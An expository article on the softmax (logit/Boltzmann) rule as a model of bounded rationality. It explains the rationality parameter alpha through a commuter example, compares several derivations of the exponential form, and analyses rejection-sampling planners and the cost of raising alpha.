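# Softmax choice over expected utility: a model of bounded rationality and its rationality parameter

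## The decision problem and the softmax rule

The softmax rule is a model of choice in decision theory, known in some fields as the logit rule and in others as the Boltzmann rule. An agent that follows it takes each action with a probability that increases with the action's expected utility, so it does not always take the best one. The rule is central to the study of bounded rationality, or decision-making with limited time, information or computation. A single number, the rationality parameter alpha, determines how strongly the agent favours better actions.

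### Expected utility

In the standard theory an agent has a set of actions and must take one of them. The action leads to an outcome, which may depend on facts the agent does not know, and each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good it is. The number can stand for several things. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, lists among the candidates a score that an experimenter stipulates, reproductive fitness, pleasure, and preference as a person's choices reveal it. The arithmetic is the same in every case. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

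EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of p(o given a) × u(o)

A commuter has three ways to get to work. The train always gives a utility of 1.0. The motorway gives 1.2 on a clear morning and 0.4 on a jammed one, and the two are equally likely, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The back road always gives 0.2. A commuter who maximises expected utility takes the train every day, even though the motorway would be better on clear mornings.

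Mixing the three routes at random cannot improve on always taking the best one. The expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of the routes' expected utilities, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. A softmax agent therefore loses expected utility whenever it departs from the best action. Any justification for the rule has to appeal to something the utilities leave out, usually the effort of finding the best action.

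### Why not always maximise

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described the "economic man" of traditional theory as someone with clear and extensive knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences, and enough computational skill to find the highest-ranked course of action. Simon doubted that real decision makers, including business firms, are much like this. The gap is easy to see in problems that are simple to state. Icard repeats an old example about a bet on the millionth digit of pi. The definition of pi determines the digit, so an ideal reasoner would stake any sum on the right answer, and by that standard a person who hesitates is irrational. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best play, but nobody can compute it.

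The same difficulty arises outside mathematics and games. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give the example of finding the longest straw in a collection. One can measure every straw in a small collection, but for an enormous, disordered heap there is no obviously better method than picking straws at random until one is long enough. To be certain of finding the longest, an agent must inspect every straw, so the work grows with the size of the heap. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, object that perfectly rational decision-makers ignore the resources they use to determine the best action.

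A natural repair is to subtract a penalty for deliberation from the utility and maximise the difference. Ortega and colleagues object that this difference is typically harder to maximise than the utility alone. Working it out also takes deliberation, which requires a further penalty, and so on without end. Icard agrees that this is a problem for an agent that tries to do the calculation itself, but denies that it is one for a theorist who does it from outside. The theorist can judge that an agent deliberated too long, or not long enough, without assuming that the agent ever considered how long to deliberate. This seems right, but it means that a formula balancing utility against the penalty may describe good behaviour correctly without giving the agent a procedure to follow.

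Simon proposed a rule he called satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, which Simon defined as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory" (quoted in Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of his 1955 paper), and takes the first option that reaches it. For example, someone selling a house might set an acceptable price and accept the first offer that meets it, without waiting for a better one. The rule is meant to let the search stop early. But under this rule, all offers above the threshold are equally acceptable, however far apart they are, so the seller takes whichever comes first. The softmax rule keeps the idea that a decent action is often good enough, but replaces the threshold with a graded preference.

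### The rule and its limits

The rule gives the probability P(a) that the agent takes action a:

P(a) = Q(a) × exp(alpha × EU(a)) / Z

Q(a) is the prior, the probability that the agent would take action a before considering any utilities. EU(a) is the expected utility of a, and alpha is the rationality parameter. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. Z is the sum of Q(b) × exp(alpha × EU(b)) over all available actions b, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one.

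Ortega and colleagues interpret Q as the agent's prior knowledge of which choices tend to be good, while Icard treats it as a default, which may be just an ingrained habit that takes effort to override. When there is no reason to favour any action, Q is uniform and drops out of the formula.

Comparing two actions removes Z and shows more plainly what the rule does:

P(a) / P(b) = [Q(a) / Q(b)] × exp(alpha × (EU(a) − EU(b)))

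With a uniform prior, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their expected utilities, and each additional unit of difference multiplies the odds by the same factor. Adding the same amount to every utility therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but rescaling the utilities changes them, so a value of alpha means little without the unit of utility. Other increasing functions would also favour better actions, and there are several competing answers to why the weighting should be exponential.

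When alpha is 0, every exponential equals 1 and the agent acts on its prior. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) identifies this case with an agent that has no computational resources, but an agent might also disregard utilities because it does not care about them. As alpha grows without bound, the probability of every suboptimal action goes to zero, and the agent becomes the maximiser of the standard theory. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability in proportion to their priors. (Ortega and colleagues give them equal shares, which is correct when the prior is uniform.) An action with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero for every alpha, however good it is.

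When alpha is negative, the agent is more likely to choose actions with lower expected utility. As alpha goes to minus infinity, it chooses only the worst actions. Negative values don't suit an agent's own planning, but they are useful for modeling an opponent whose choices work against the agent.

### Three actions at four values of alpha

The table below shows the commuter's choice probabilities under a uniform prior. The last column gives the variance of utility, which is the average squared distance of an action's expected utility from the mean, both computed with the choice probabilities in that row.

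| alpha | Train (1.0) | Motorway (0.8) | Back road (0.2) | Average utility | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.996 | 0.0007 |

As alpha increases, the probability of taking the back road approaches zero well before the probability of taking the motorway does. At alpha = 5, the commuter hardly ever takes the back road but still takes the motorway more than a quarter of the time, because the motorway is only slightly worse than the train.

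A different prior changes the choice probabilities a good deal when alpha is small. Suppose habit puts 80 per cent of Q on the back road and 10 per cent on each of the other two options. At alpha = 1 the commuter still takes the back road about two days in three. At alpha = 5 the commuter takes it only about one day in ten, and takes the train 66 per cent of the time.

The motorway column does something less expected. Its probability rises from 0.33 to 0.36 before it falls. The reason lies in how each probability responds to alpha. *Abstract Formulation of the SEU Sensitivity Model* (2026), a technical report on fitting the rule to choices, derives the rate of change:

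dP(a)/d(alpha) = P(a) × (EU(a) − average utility)

As alpha increases, an action gains probability while its expected utility is above the agent's current average and loses probability once it is below. The motorway, with an expected utility of 0.8, gains probability until alpha reaches about 1.4 and loses it after that. The same report claims that every action except the best loses probability at every value of alpha. This claim does not follow from the derivative, and the motorway is a counterexample.

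The derivative also shows what a small increase in alpha is worth. Multiply both sides by EU(a) and add up over the actions. The left side becomes the rate at which average utility changes. The right side becomes the average of the squared utilities minus the square of the average, which is the variance:

d(average utility)/d(alpha) = variance of utility under the current choice probabilities

Average utility rises with alpha at a rate equal to the variance of utility across the agent's choices. A variance is never negative, so a larger alpha never lowers average utility, and it raises average utility whenever the agent is still choosing among actions of different value. In the table, the rate falls from 0.116 to 0.0007. Raising alpha from 0 to 5 increases the commuter's average utility by 0.27, and raising it from 5 to 20 adds another 0.06. The gains shrink because little variance is left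 once the agent takes the best action nearly every time.

The gains from raising alpha can grow before they shrink, though. Suppose one action is worth 1, another 999 are worth 0, and the prior is uniform. At alpha = 0 the agent almost never picks the good action, the variance of utility is about 0.001, and a small increase in alpha barely raises expected utility. The rate of gain, which equals this variance, climbs to a peak of 0.25 when alpha is about 6.9 and the agent picks the good action half the time, then declines. Ortega and colleagues report diminishing gains in a simulation with a million options, but that result depends on the particular spread of utilities they chose. For any finite set of actions, the gains eventually approach zero.

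### Mistakes at a fixed rate

A simpler model of an imperfect chooser is epsilon-greedy choice, a term from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward. The agent usually takes the best action, but on a fixed fraction of occasions it picks an action uniformly at random. This model and the softmax rule can predict the same overall error rate but differ in which errors they predict.

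If the fixed-rate commuter chooses at random on 42 per cent of mornings, it takes the train 72 per cent of the time, the same as the softmax commuter at alpha = 5. Its mistakes are split equally between the motorway and the back road, at about 14 per cent of mornings each, whereas the softmax commuter makes the less harmful mistake 20 times as often as the more harmful one. Average utility is 0.94 under softmax and 0.86 under the fixed rate, so the fixed-rate commuter loses more than twice as much utility from the same number of errors. If the back road's utility fell to −10, the fixed-rate commuter would still use it one morning in seven, while the softmax commuter would in practice never use it.

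The models also differ when two options are nearly tied. If the motorway improved to 0.999, a softmax commuter would use it about as often as the train, while the fixed-rate commuter would still use it exactly as often as the back road.

The comparison does not always favour softmax. Softmax can make each bad action unlikely, but many bad actions can together be likely. Suppose the commuter has a thousand back roads worth 0.2 each, and the prior Q is uniform over all the routes. At alpha = 5 the softmax commuter rarely takes any given back road, but takes one of them 93 per cent of the time and the train only 5 per cent. The fixed-rate commuter still catches the train on most mornings. This result depends on the choice of Q. If Q instead gives the back roads a total probability of one third, the original numbers return.

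### A description and a procedure

One use of the softmax rule is to describe other people's behaviour. An observer counts how often people take each action, finds a value of alpha that fits, and predicts what they will do next. The observer need not assume anything about how people make their choices. Suppose that out of a hundred commuters, 72 take the train, 27 the motorway and one the back road. The rule with alpha = 5 fits these counts well. Yet each commuter may take the route they prefer every day, with preferences that differ in ways the observer cannot see. Icard calls this the conservative interpretation, in which every commuter maximises expected utility and the randomness reflects the observer's incomplete knowledge. On a more radical interpretation, each individual's own choices vary at random. An observer cannot distinguish between the two interpretations from a single day's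 counts.

The rule's other use is as a procedure that a planner carries out. A designer chooses alpha, and the rule's success depends on how good the resulting actions are and how much work they take. Learning programs also use the rule because occasionally trying an action that looks inferior can reveal that it is better than it seemed, a reason that has little to do with saving effort. Success in one use is not evidence of success in the other. The rule might predict commuters' choices accurately even if none of them computes anything like it, and a planner might use it successfully even if no person has ever chosen that way.

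The normalizing constant Z is a sum over every action, so a planner that calculated the softmax probabilities directly would first need the expected utility of every action. It could then just choose the action with the largest expected utility. Softmax choice saves work only if the planner can draw an action with the right probability without computing Z.

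## Why the rule is exponential, and what alpha means in each derivation

Exponential weighting is one of several rules that favour better actions. An agent could also choose each action in proportion to the square of its expected utility, or add normally distributed noise to the utilities and take the largest total. Four lines of argument lead to the exponential rule, but they make different assumptions about the agent, and alpha measures something different in each.

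### Odds that ignore the other options

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If a commuter takes the train twice as often as the motorway, closing the back road should leave that ratio at two to one. The fixed-rate commuter violates IIA because the ratio of train to motorway trips falls from about five to one to less than four to one when the back road closes.

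IIA alone does not make the weighting exponential, since a commuter who weights each route by the square of its expected utility also satisfies IIA. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) therefore uses a stronger version, in which the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their expected utilities. It requires this because utility has no natural zero point, so adding the same amount to every utility should change nothing.

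The proof is short. Let f(d) be the odds of one action over another whose expected utility is lower by d. Take three actions, where a beats b by d1 and b beats c by d2. The odds of a over b, multiplied by the odds of b over c, equal the odds of a over c, so

f(d1) × f(d2) = f(d1 + d2)

If we also assume that better actions are always more likely, the only solutions are f(d) = exp(alpha × d) with alpha above zero. For example, if a difference of 0.1 doubles the odds, a difference of 0.2 must quadruple them and 0.3 must multiply them by eight. The argument needs the third action because with only two there is no chain of odds to multiply, and many other increasing functions satisfy the condition.

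Alpha is the constant that the proof leaves free. One extra unit of utility multiplies an option's odds of being chosen by e^alpha. The proof does not explain why the agent chooses at random.

### Chance and choice

A new option can make a softmax agent worse off if the agent's own random choices are worth only their average utility, as lotteries are in the standard theory. With only the train and the motorway available, the commuter at alpha = 1 gets an average utility of 0.91. When the back road opens, the average falls to 0.77, because the commuter sometimes takes it.

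Pitis responds by separating chance from choice. Chance covers what the world imposes on the agent, such as traffic, and there the weighted average applies. At a point of choice the agent has options, and he argues that having options can be worth more than facing a lottery with the same probabilities. He then adds two conditions on the value of a menu, meaning the set of available actions. Improving an option must never lower the menu's value. And the probability of choosing an action must depend only on how much value the menu would lose without that action. He calls the latter condition Value IIA. Together with the earlier conditions, these fix the menu's value:

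V = (1/alpha) × log(sum over actions a of exp(alpha × EU(a))) = average utility + entropy/alpha

Logarithms here are natural, and entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. Opening the back road raises the value of the commuter's menu from 1.60 to 1.82. This gain of 0.22 gives the probability of taking the back road, since 1 − exp(−0.22) is about 0.20.

Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA is a strong assumption and that his axioms do not explain why choice is valuable. There is some reason for doubt, since a menu whose best route is worth 1.0 has a value of 1.82, and at alpha = 1 a menu of ten identical trains would have a value of 3.3. The three-action proof yields the choice probabilities without Value IIA or the menu's value. Pitis needs the menu's value to extend the rule to decisions with several steps.

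### Utility plus noise

In a random utility model, the agent adds separate random noise to each action's expected utility on every occasion and picks the action with the largest total. Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s made this the standard derivation of the softmax rule in economics. To produce softmax, the noise must follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. If the distribution has scale 1/alpha, the noise falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−alpha × x)).

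To find the probability that action a wins, suppose its noisy utility is x. It wins if every other noisy utility is below x. Multiplying the probability density of x by the probabilities that each of the others falls short gives

alpha × exp(alpha × EU(a)) × exp(−alpha × x) × exp(−Z × exp(−alpha × x))

where Z is the sum of exp(alpha × EU(b)) over all actions b. It remains to integrate over x. Substituting t = exp(−alpha × x) turns the integral into exp(alpha × EU(a)) times the integral of exp(−Z × t) from zero to infinity, which is 1/Z. The result is the softmax rule with a uniform prior. A non-uniform prior acts like a fixed bonus of log(Q(a))/alpha added to each action's utility.

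Alpha is now the inverse of the noise scale. At alpha = 5 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26, slightly more than the 0.2 difference in expected utility between the train and the motorway, so the motorway often has the higher utility once noise is added.

One reason to assume Gumbel noise is a theorem that John Yellott proved in 1977, which Pitis cites. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across three or more actions, choices satisfy IIA only when the noise is Gumbel. With other noise, the odds between two actions generally depend on what else is on the menu. Pitis gives an example from Thompson sampling, a learning method in which an agent samples a value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest sample. Action a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, and action b is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Given only these two,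 the agent picks a three times as often as b. Adding an action known to be worth 3 reduces the ratio to two to one, because the new action wins only in a case that a would otherwise have won. This agent does not seem irrational, so rationality in general can hardly require IIA.

Another, more direct reason to expect Gumbel noise is that the largest of many independent draws often follows an approximately Gumbel distribution. An agent whose value estimates come from repeatedly taking maxima of noisy quantities might therefore have roughly Gumbel errors. Pitis mentions this as a possible foundation, but an exact version of the argument would have to justify the noise and follow it through each step of a plan.

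Icard points out that random utility, whether it varies between people or within one person, has nothing to do with limited resources. A commuter with a low alpha may just have changeable tastes. If the fluctuations are real, so that the motorway really is more pleasant on some mornings, the commuter benefits by choosing after they occur. With noise that averages zero, the expected value of the best option equals Pitis's V, and his premium on choice is a benefit the commuter actually receives. If the noise is only misperception, the premium disappears and the commuter gets only the average utility.

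### A price on departing from the prior

The third derivation gives the agent a reason not to maximise. The agent starts from the prior Q and pays to move away from it. It picks the probabilities P that maximise

average utility under P − (1/alpha) × KL(P from Q)

The KL divergence of P from Q is the sum of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)) over the actions. It is zero when P equals Q and positive otherwise. Ortega and colleagues call this objective the free energy, after a similar quantity in physics.

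A rearrangement solves the problem without calculus. Let P* be the softmax probabilities, with Z now including the prior, as in the general rule. Taking the logarithm of the rule gives EU(a) = (1/alpha) × [log(P*(a)/Q(a)) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

(1/alpha) × log Z − (1/alpha) × KL(P from P*)

The agent cannot affect the first term. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when P = P*, so the softmax rule is the unique solution.

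With alpha = 5 and a uniform prior, the softmax commuter gets an average utility of 0.94 and an information penalty of 0.09, for a net value of 0.85. Always taking the train gives a utility of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.22, for a net value of 0.78. Choosing uniformly gives 0.67 with no penalty. Alpha sets the exchange rate between information and utility, so each unit of KL divergence from the prior reduces net value by 1/alpha, or 0.2 here. The agent favors the better options more strongly until the added penalty would outweigh the gain in average utility.

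With a uniform prior, this objective and Pitis's V give the same choice probabilities, so those probabilities alone can't show which objective is right. The two differ, however, on whether an extra option is worth having. The net value under the KL cost equals V minus log(n)/alpha, where n is the number of actions. At alpha = 1, opening the back road lowers the commuter's net value from 0.91 to 0.72, while V rises.

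Icard describes an argument by Mattsson and Weibull (2002) for measuring the cost of control by KL divergence, based on conditions that any such cost should meet. The cost must be continuous, be zero only if the agent keeps its prior, stay the same when the actions are relabelled, and rise when the agent rules out more actions. Dividing a decision into stages must also leave the total cost unchanged. For the commuter who first decides whether to drive and then picks a road, the divergence is 0.31 for the first stage and 0.14 for the second, which add up to the 0.45 for choosing among all three routes at once. Only multiples of KL divergence meet all the conditions. The condition on stages is the most demanding, and it fails for anyone who finds one comparison of three things harder than two comparisons of two things.

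Ortega and colleagues derive the cost from random search. An agent draws points from a large set until one lands in a target set inside it. If the target occupies a fraction p of the large set, the agent needs 1/p draws on average. They require the cost to depend continuously on p alone, to be larger for smaller targets, and to add up when the agent narrows a set in stages. The fractions multiply across stages, so the cost must turn products into sums. The only function that meets these requirements is −(1/alpha) × log p, which is 1/alpha times the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

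To apply this to choice, they represent the prior as the large set and the agent's final probabilities as the target. Each action has a slice of both sets, with share Q(a) of the large set and P(a) of the target. The total search cost is then the average cost of hitting the target within an action's slice, plus KL(P from Q)/alpha. They define an action's utility as a constant minus the search cost within its slice, so minimising the total cost is the same as maximising the free energy.

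I expect that most agents don't count the cost of search logarithmically. A logarithmic cost rises as much from 10 expected draws to 100 as from 100 to 1,000, although the second increase takes ten times as many extra draws.

If every draw took the same effort, it would take the agent ten times as much effort. Much of the argument also depends on how utility is defined. Here utility describes how easily a search succeeds, but the utilities in a decision problem are usually set independently of the search, as the commuter's are. The agent must then adjust how readily it accepts proposals to match those utilities, as the rejection-sampling planner does.

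In *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, Braun, Ortega and colleagues derive the logarithm from physics. Compressing a gas particle into a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −log p and reduces uncertainty about where the particle is. If an agent's deliberation is a physical process like this, 1/alpha is the energy needed per unit of information, and it rises with temperature. Icard notes that a real brain or computer will use more energy than this ideal minimum, and he calls it a bold hypothesis that one conversion factor could account for the amount used. Ortega and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption, that the single number alpha can represent limits on time, memory and everything else.

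Ortega and Lee (2018), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show that the KL term is also equivalent to an imaginary opponent. The agent picks its probabilities, then the opponent subtracts an amount from each action's utility and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. The opponent does best by subtracting most from the actions whose probabilities the agent has raised furthest above their priors. At the solution, every action has the same utility after the subtraction. For the commuter at alpha = 5, all three routes end up at 0.85, apart from a shared constant. Alpha now measures how steeply the opponent's penalty rises, so a high alpha means a weak opponent. On this reading, the agent randomises to protect itself against the opponent and need not be short of computation.

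### Paying to learn the state of the world

Rational inattention, which Matějka and McKay connected to the softmax rule in 2015, concerns an agent that does not know the state of the world and pays to learn about it. The cost is the mutual information between state and action, divided by alpha. Mutual information measures how much an observer could infer about the state by watching what the agent does. As Icard shows, it equals the average KL divergence between the agent's choice probabilities in each state and its overall frequency of each action. The solution is

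P(a given s) = Q(a) × exp(alpha × u(a, s)) / Z(s)

where u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s and Z(s) makes the probabilities add to one. The exponent contains the utility in the actual state, where the earlier derivations had expected utility. The prior Q(a) is no longer a given habit either. It must equal the average of P(a given s) over the states, so the agent in effect chooses the best prior for its circumstances.

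Suppose the commuter can check the traffic before leaving. At alpha = 5, the optimal prior puts 76 per cent on the train, 24 per cent on the motorway and nothing on the back road, which is worse than the train in every state. The commuter takes the motorway on 46 per cent of clear mornings and on fewer than 2 per cent of jammed ones. If alpha is below about 3, checking is not worthwhile, and the commuter takes the train every day.

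Low alpha therefore has opposite effects in the two cost models. A commuter with a low alpha chooses almost at random among the three routes if the prior is fixed and uniform, but always takes the route that is best on average if the prior is optimised. The optimised version produces random choice only when the commuter is uncertain about the state. If the commuter already knew every utility, the best prior would put all its weight on the best route, and the commuter would always take it.

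### How much the agreement counts

Much of the agreement among the derivations reflects one assumption in several forms, although Pitis takes the convergence of several axiom systems on one formula as evidence of its "structural importance". Luce's argument assumes IIA, and Yellott's theorem uses IIA to single out Gumbel noise. Pitis also cites a 2015 result by Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, in which IIA singles out entropy from a broad family of costs on choice probabilities. The arguments for the KL cost do not mention IIA, but they require costs to add when probabilities multiply. Luce's proof has the same structure, with utility differences in place of costs. Any argument with this structure will produce an exponential or a logarithm.

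The derivations also describe different agents, which matters for advice. Suppose two commuters both follow the rule at alpha = 5 with a uniform prior. One has tastes that vary from morning to morning, and the other finds it costly to settle on the best route, but an observer sees the same choices from both. If every route except the train closes, the commuter with varying tastes loses, because the value of the menu falls from 1.07 to 1.0. The other gains, because average utility rises from 0.94 to 1.0 and there is nothing left to deliberate about. An observer could tell them apart by giving them more time to decide, which should raise alpha only for the commuter who finds deciding costly.

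The derivations lead to the same formula, so it is not an accident of one model. But this gives little reason to believe that the rule fits a particular agent. The fit depends on whether the assumption the derivations share holds for the options in question, and in some familiar cases it does not.

### Ten paraphrases and one different reply

Pitis considers a language model choosing among eleven candidate replies of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another while the eleventh says something different. With a uniform prior, the softmax rule gives each reply probability 1/11, so the shared message gets about 91 per cent and the different one about 9 per cent. Raising alpha does not change this, because the utilities are equal. Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. It later became known as the red bus/blue bus problem, in which the axiom predicts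 that painting half the buses another colour will draw passengers from other transport.

The same problem affects reward models, which developers train on human comparisons to score a language model's replies. Reward models trained under IIA misrank replies when one category contains many near-duplicates (Xu and colleagues, 2023, cited by Pitis).

In the random utility model, the error comes from assuming that the noise is independent across actions. Someone who happens to like the message of one paraphrase today will like all ten, so the ten should not get ten separate chances to be chosen. Nested logit, which McFadden introduced in 1978, corrects for this by sorting similar actions into groups called nests. The agent uses one value of alpha to choose a nest and another, usually larger, to choose an action within it. IIA still holds inside each nest. If a nest of ten paraphrases competes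 with a single reply, all of equal utility, the odds of choosing a paraphrase are 10 raised to the power (alpha between nests / alpha within the nest). If the two alphas are equal, the odds are ten to one, as before. If the alpha within the nest is twice as large, the odds fall to about three to one, and they approach even as it grows further.

In the cost model, the uniform prior causes the problem, as it did with the commuter's thousand back roads. We can fix it by giving each message half of the prior and dividing the first half among its ten paraphrases, so that each paraphrase gets 5 per cent and the different reply gets 50. Ortega and colleagues show that such a division never affects the other options, because ten copies with a tenth of the weight each contribute exactly as much to Z as the original did. For this to hold when the copies differ in utility, the original must take the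 value (1/alpha) × log of the average of exp(alpha × utility) over its copies, weighted by their shares of the prior.

Dividing the prior among copies still violates strict IIA. Adding a blue bus halves the red bus's prior, which also halves its odds against the train. The dependence on the menu is now in Q instead of the choice rule. Both remedies also require someone to decide in advance which options are copies, which is a matter of degree when paraphrases differ slightly in tone or accuracy.

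An agent that optimises its prior, as in rational inattention, avoids this difficulty when the state is uncertain. Copies that have the same utility in every state affect its choices only through their combined prior weight, so adding more copies does not change the optimal combined weight. But if eleven replies are already known to be equally good, every prior over them is equally good too, and the optimisation does not determine how to divide the probability among them.

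## Choosing by rejection sampling, and what alpha costs

A planner can draw an action with the softmax probabilities without computing Z. Ortega and colleagues do this by rejection sampling, a method that draws proposals from one distribution and keeps each with a probability chosen so that the kept ones follow another. The planner must be able to draw actions from the prior Q and compute the expected utility of each action it draws. Suppose for now that this computation is exact. The planner also needs an aspiration level, U*, to compare each proposal with.

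The planner then repeats three steps until it accepts something:

1. Draw an action a from Q.
2. Compute the acceptance probability, exp(alpha × (EU(a) − U*)).
3. Draw a number evenly between 0 and 1. If it is no larger than the acceptance probability, take action a and stop. Otherwise discard a and go back to step 1.

U* must be at least as high as the best available expected utility, because otherwise some acceptance probabilities would exceed 1. If the commuter with alpha = 5 sets U* to 1.0, the value of the train, she accepts the train every time it comes up, the motorway 37 per cent of the time and the back road 2 per cent of the time. Simon's house seller also judges offers one at a time but uses a fixed threshold, whereas here the chance of acceptance falls smoothly as an action gets worse.

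### Why the accepted actions follow the softmax rule

In any one round, the planner proposes a with probability Q(a) and then accepts it with the probability in step 2. The round therefore ends in action a with probability

Q(a) × exp(alpha × (EU(a) − U*))

Adding this up over all actions gives p, the chance that a round ends in any acceptance at all:

p = exp(−alpha × U*) × Z

Z is the same sum as before, which is also the average of exp(alpha × EU) under the prior. After a rejection the planner starts over, so the probability that it finally takes a is a's share of p. Dividing the first expression by the second gives Q(a) × exp(alpha × EU(a)) / Z, which is the softmax rule. U* cancels, so any valid aspiration level produces the same choice probabilities.

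The proof requires every proposal to be an independent draw from the same Q, so a rejected action can come up again. Ortega and colleagues describe one version of their planner as inspecting options without replacement, which changes the result when there are few options. At alpha = 5, a commuter who crosses off each rejected route takes the train 81 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent under the softmax rule. The commuter also needs fewer proposals, 1.7 on average instead of 2.2, so crossing off rejected routes is better for anyone who only wants a good route. With a million options and a few hundred proposals, repeats are so rare that the difference hardly matters.

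### The expected number of proposals

Each round succeeds with probability p, so the number of proposals N follows a geometric distribution, and its average is 1/p:

E[N] = exp(alpha × U*) / Z

The number of proposals varies considerably around this average. When p is small, a planner must allow for about 4.6 times E[N] proposals to have a 99 per cent chance of an acceptance.

Taking logarithms shows what the planner pays for. The logarithm of E[N] is alpha × U* − log Z. From the softmax rule itself, log Z equals alpha times the average utility of the choice, minus the KL divergence of the choice probabilities from the prior. Substituting gives

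log E[N] = alpha × (U* − average utility) + KL(P from Q)

The first term is alpha times the average shortfall from the aspiration level, and the second is the KL divergence from the free-energy derivation. Neither can be negative. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) drops the first term and concludes that the planner needs at least exp(KL) proposals on average. For the commuter at alpha = 5, the two terms are 0.32 and 0.45, so the bound is 1.6 proposals and the true average is 2.2. The KL divergence alone understates the number of proposals needed, and the shortfall term can be much larger than in this example.

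With U* at the maximum, the expected number of proposals, E[N], levels off as alpha grows. A very large alpha makes the planner reject everything except the best actions, so E[N] approaches one divided by the prior probability of a best action. If one action out of a thousand is best and the prior is uniform, that limit is a thousand proposals, about the same as checking every action once.

When U* equals the best expected utility, no other acceptance test could lower the planner's average number of proposals, E[N], while keeping the choice probabilities exact. *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, a 2024 paper on transmitting random samples, contains a short proof for any method that draws independent proposals in order and decides when to stop without knowing what comes next. Such a method can take action a only if it has proposed a. During the search, a comes up E[N]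 × Q(a) times on average, so P(a) can't exceed this, and E[N] must be at least P(a)/Q(a) for every action. For the commuter's train the ratio is 0.72 divided by 0.33, or 2.2, which is the average number of proposals rejection sampling takes.

### Three routes and a million policies

With U* at 1.0 and a uniform prior, the commuter needs 1.3 proposals on average at alpha = 1, 2.2 at alpha = 5 and 2.9 at alpha = 20. Checking all three routes takes three evaluations and always finds the best one, the train. Rejection sampling therefore saves about 0.1 evaluations on average at alpha = 20. It saves about 0.8 at alpha = 5, but the commuter then takes a worse route more than a quarter of the time.

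The method does far better on a larger problem. Ortega and colleagues simulate a choice among a million policies spaced evenly from x = 0 to x = 1, where the policy at x has utility x². The best policy has utility 1. The table shows the number of samples needed and the average shortfall from that utility, with a uniform prior and U* = 1.

| alpha | Expected proposals | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
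| 10 | 19 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 199 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | about 2,000 | 0.001 |

The columns show E[N] close to 2 × alpha and the shortfall close to 1/alpha. Near the maximum, a policy d below x = 1 has a utility of about 1 − 2d, so the fraction of policies with utility within s of the maximum is about s/2. If a policy falls short of the maximum by s, the planner accepts it with probability exp(−alpha × s). Averaging this over the policies gives an acceptance probability of p = 1/(2 × alpha), and the accepted policies have an average shortfall of 1/alpha.

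This calculation doesn't depend on the number of policies. With a billion policies spread in the same way, the planner would still need about 200 proposals to come within 0.01 of the best, whereas an exhaustive search would take a thousand times longer than before. The number of policies matters only when alpha approaches it, because the planner is then trying to distinguish among the few best. With the original million policies, the number of proposals needed levels off at a million.

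Rejection sampling does not suit every large problem, however. If one action is worth 1 and the other 999 are worth 0, a planner with alpha = 6.9 picks the good action half the time, using about 500 proposals. A planner that inspected 500 of the 1,000 actions would also find the good one half the time. Rejection sampling saves nothing here because no other action is nearly as good as the best. In the million-policy problem, one policy in 200 comes within 0.01 of the maximum, and the planner can take any of them.

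### Setting the aspiration level

The planner has to choose U* before it knows the best expected utility. If it sets U* too high, the choice probabilities stay correct but the search takes longer. An excess of d multiplies the expected number of proposals by exp(alpha × d). A commuter at alpha = 5 who sets U* to 2.0 when the best route is worth 1.0 needs about 320 proposals on average to choose among three routes. In the million-policy problem at alpha = 100, setting U* to 1.1 raises the average from 199 proposals to more than four million, so checking every policy would be faster.

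Setting U* too low shortens the search but changes the choices. Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, cap the acceptance probability at 1, so the planner accepts every proposal above U* and treats all such actions as equally good. With U* = 0.5 and alpha = 5, the commuter takes the train 45 per cent of the time, the motorway 45 per cent and the back road 10 per cent. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) draws the same conclusion for language models, where the proposals are candidate replies. When the rejection threshold is not a true upper bound, the accepted replies no longer follow the intended distribution.

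If alpha rises while U* stays below the maximum, the planner becomes Simon's satisficer, which accepts everything above the aspiration level and, in the limit, nothing below. It no longer follows the softmax rule, but this can be a better way to search. In the million-policy problem, a planner that accepts the first policy worth at least 0.99 needs about 200 proposals, the same as the softmax planner at alpha = 100, but its average shortfall is 0.005, half the softmax planner's. For any fixed acceptance rate, average utility is highest when the accepted proposals are the best ones, and the softmax planner accepts some worse ones.

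The satisficer's advantage depends on a well-placed threshold. If the best policy were worth only 0.98, a planner with a threshold of 0.99 would search forever. A softmax planner with alpha = 100 and U* set to 0.99 would still choose correctly, but would need exp(100 × 0.01), or about 2.7, times as many proposals as with a perfect U*. The softmax rule is therefore safer when the planner knows the maximum only roughly.

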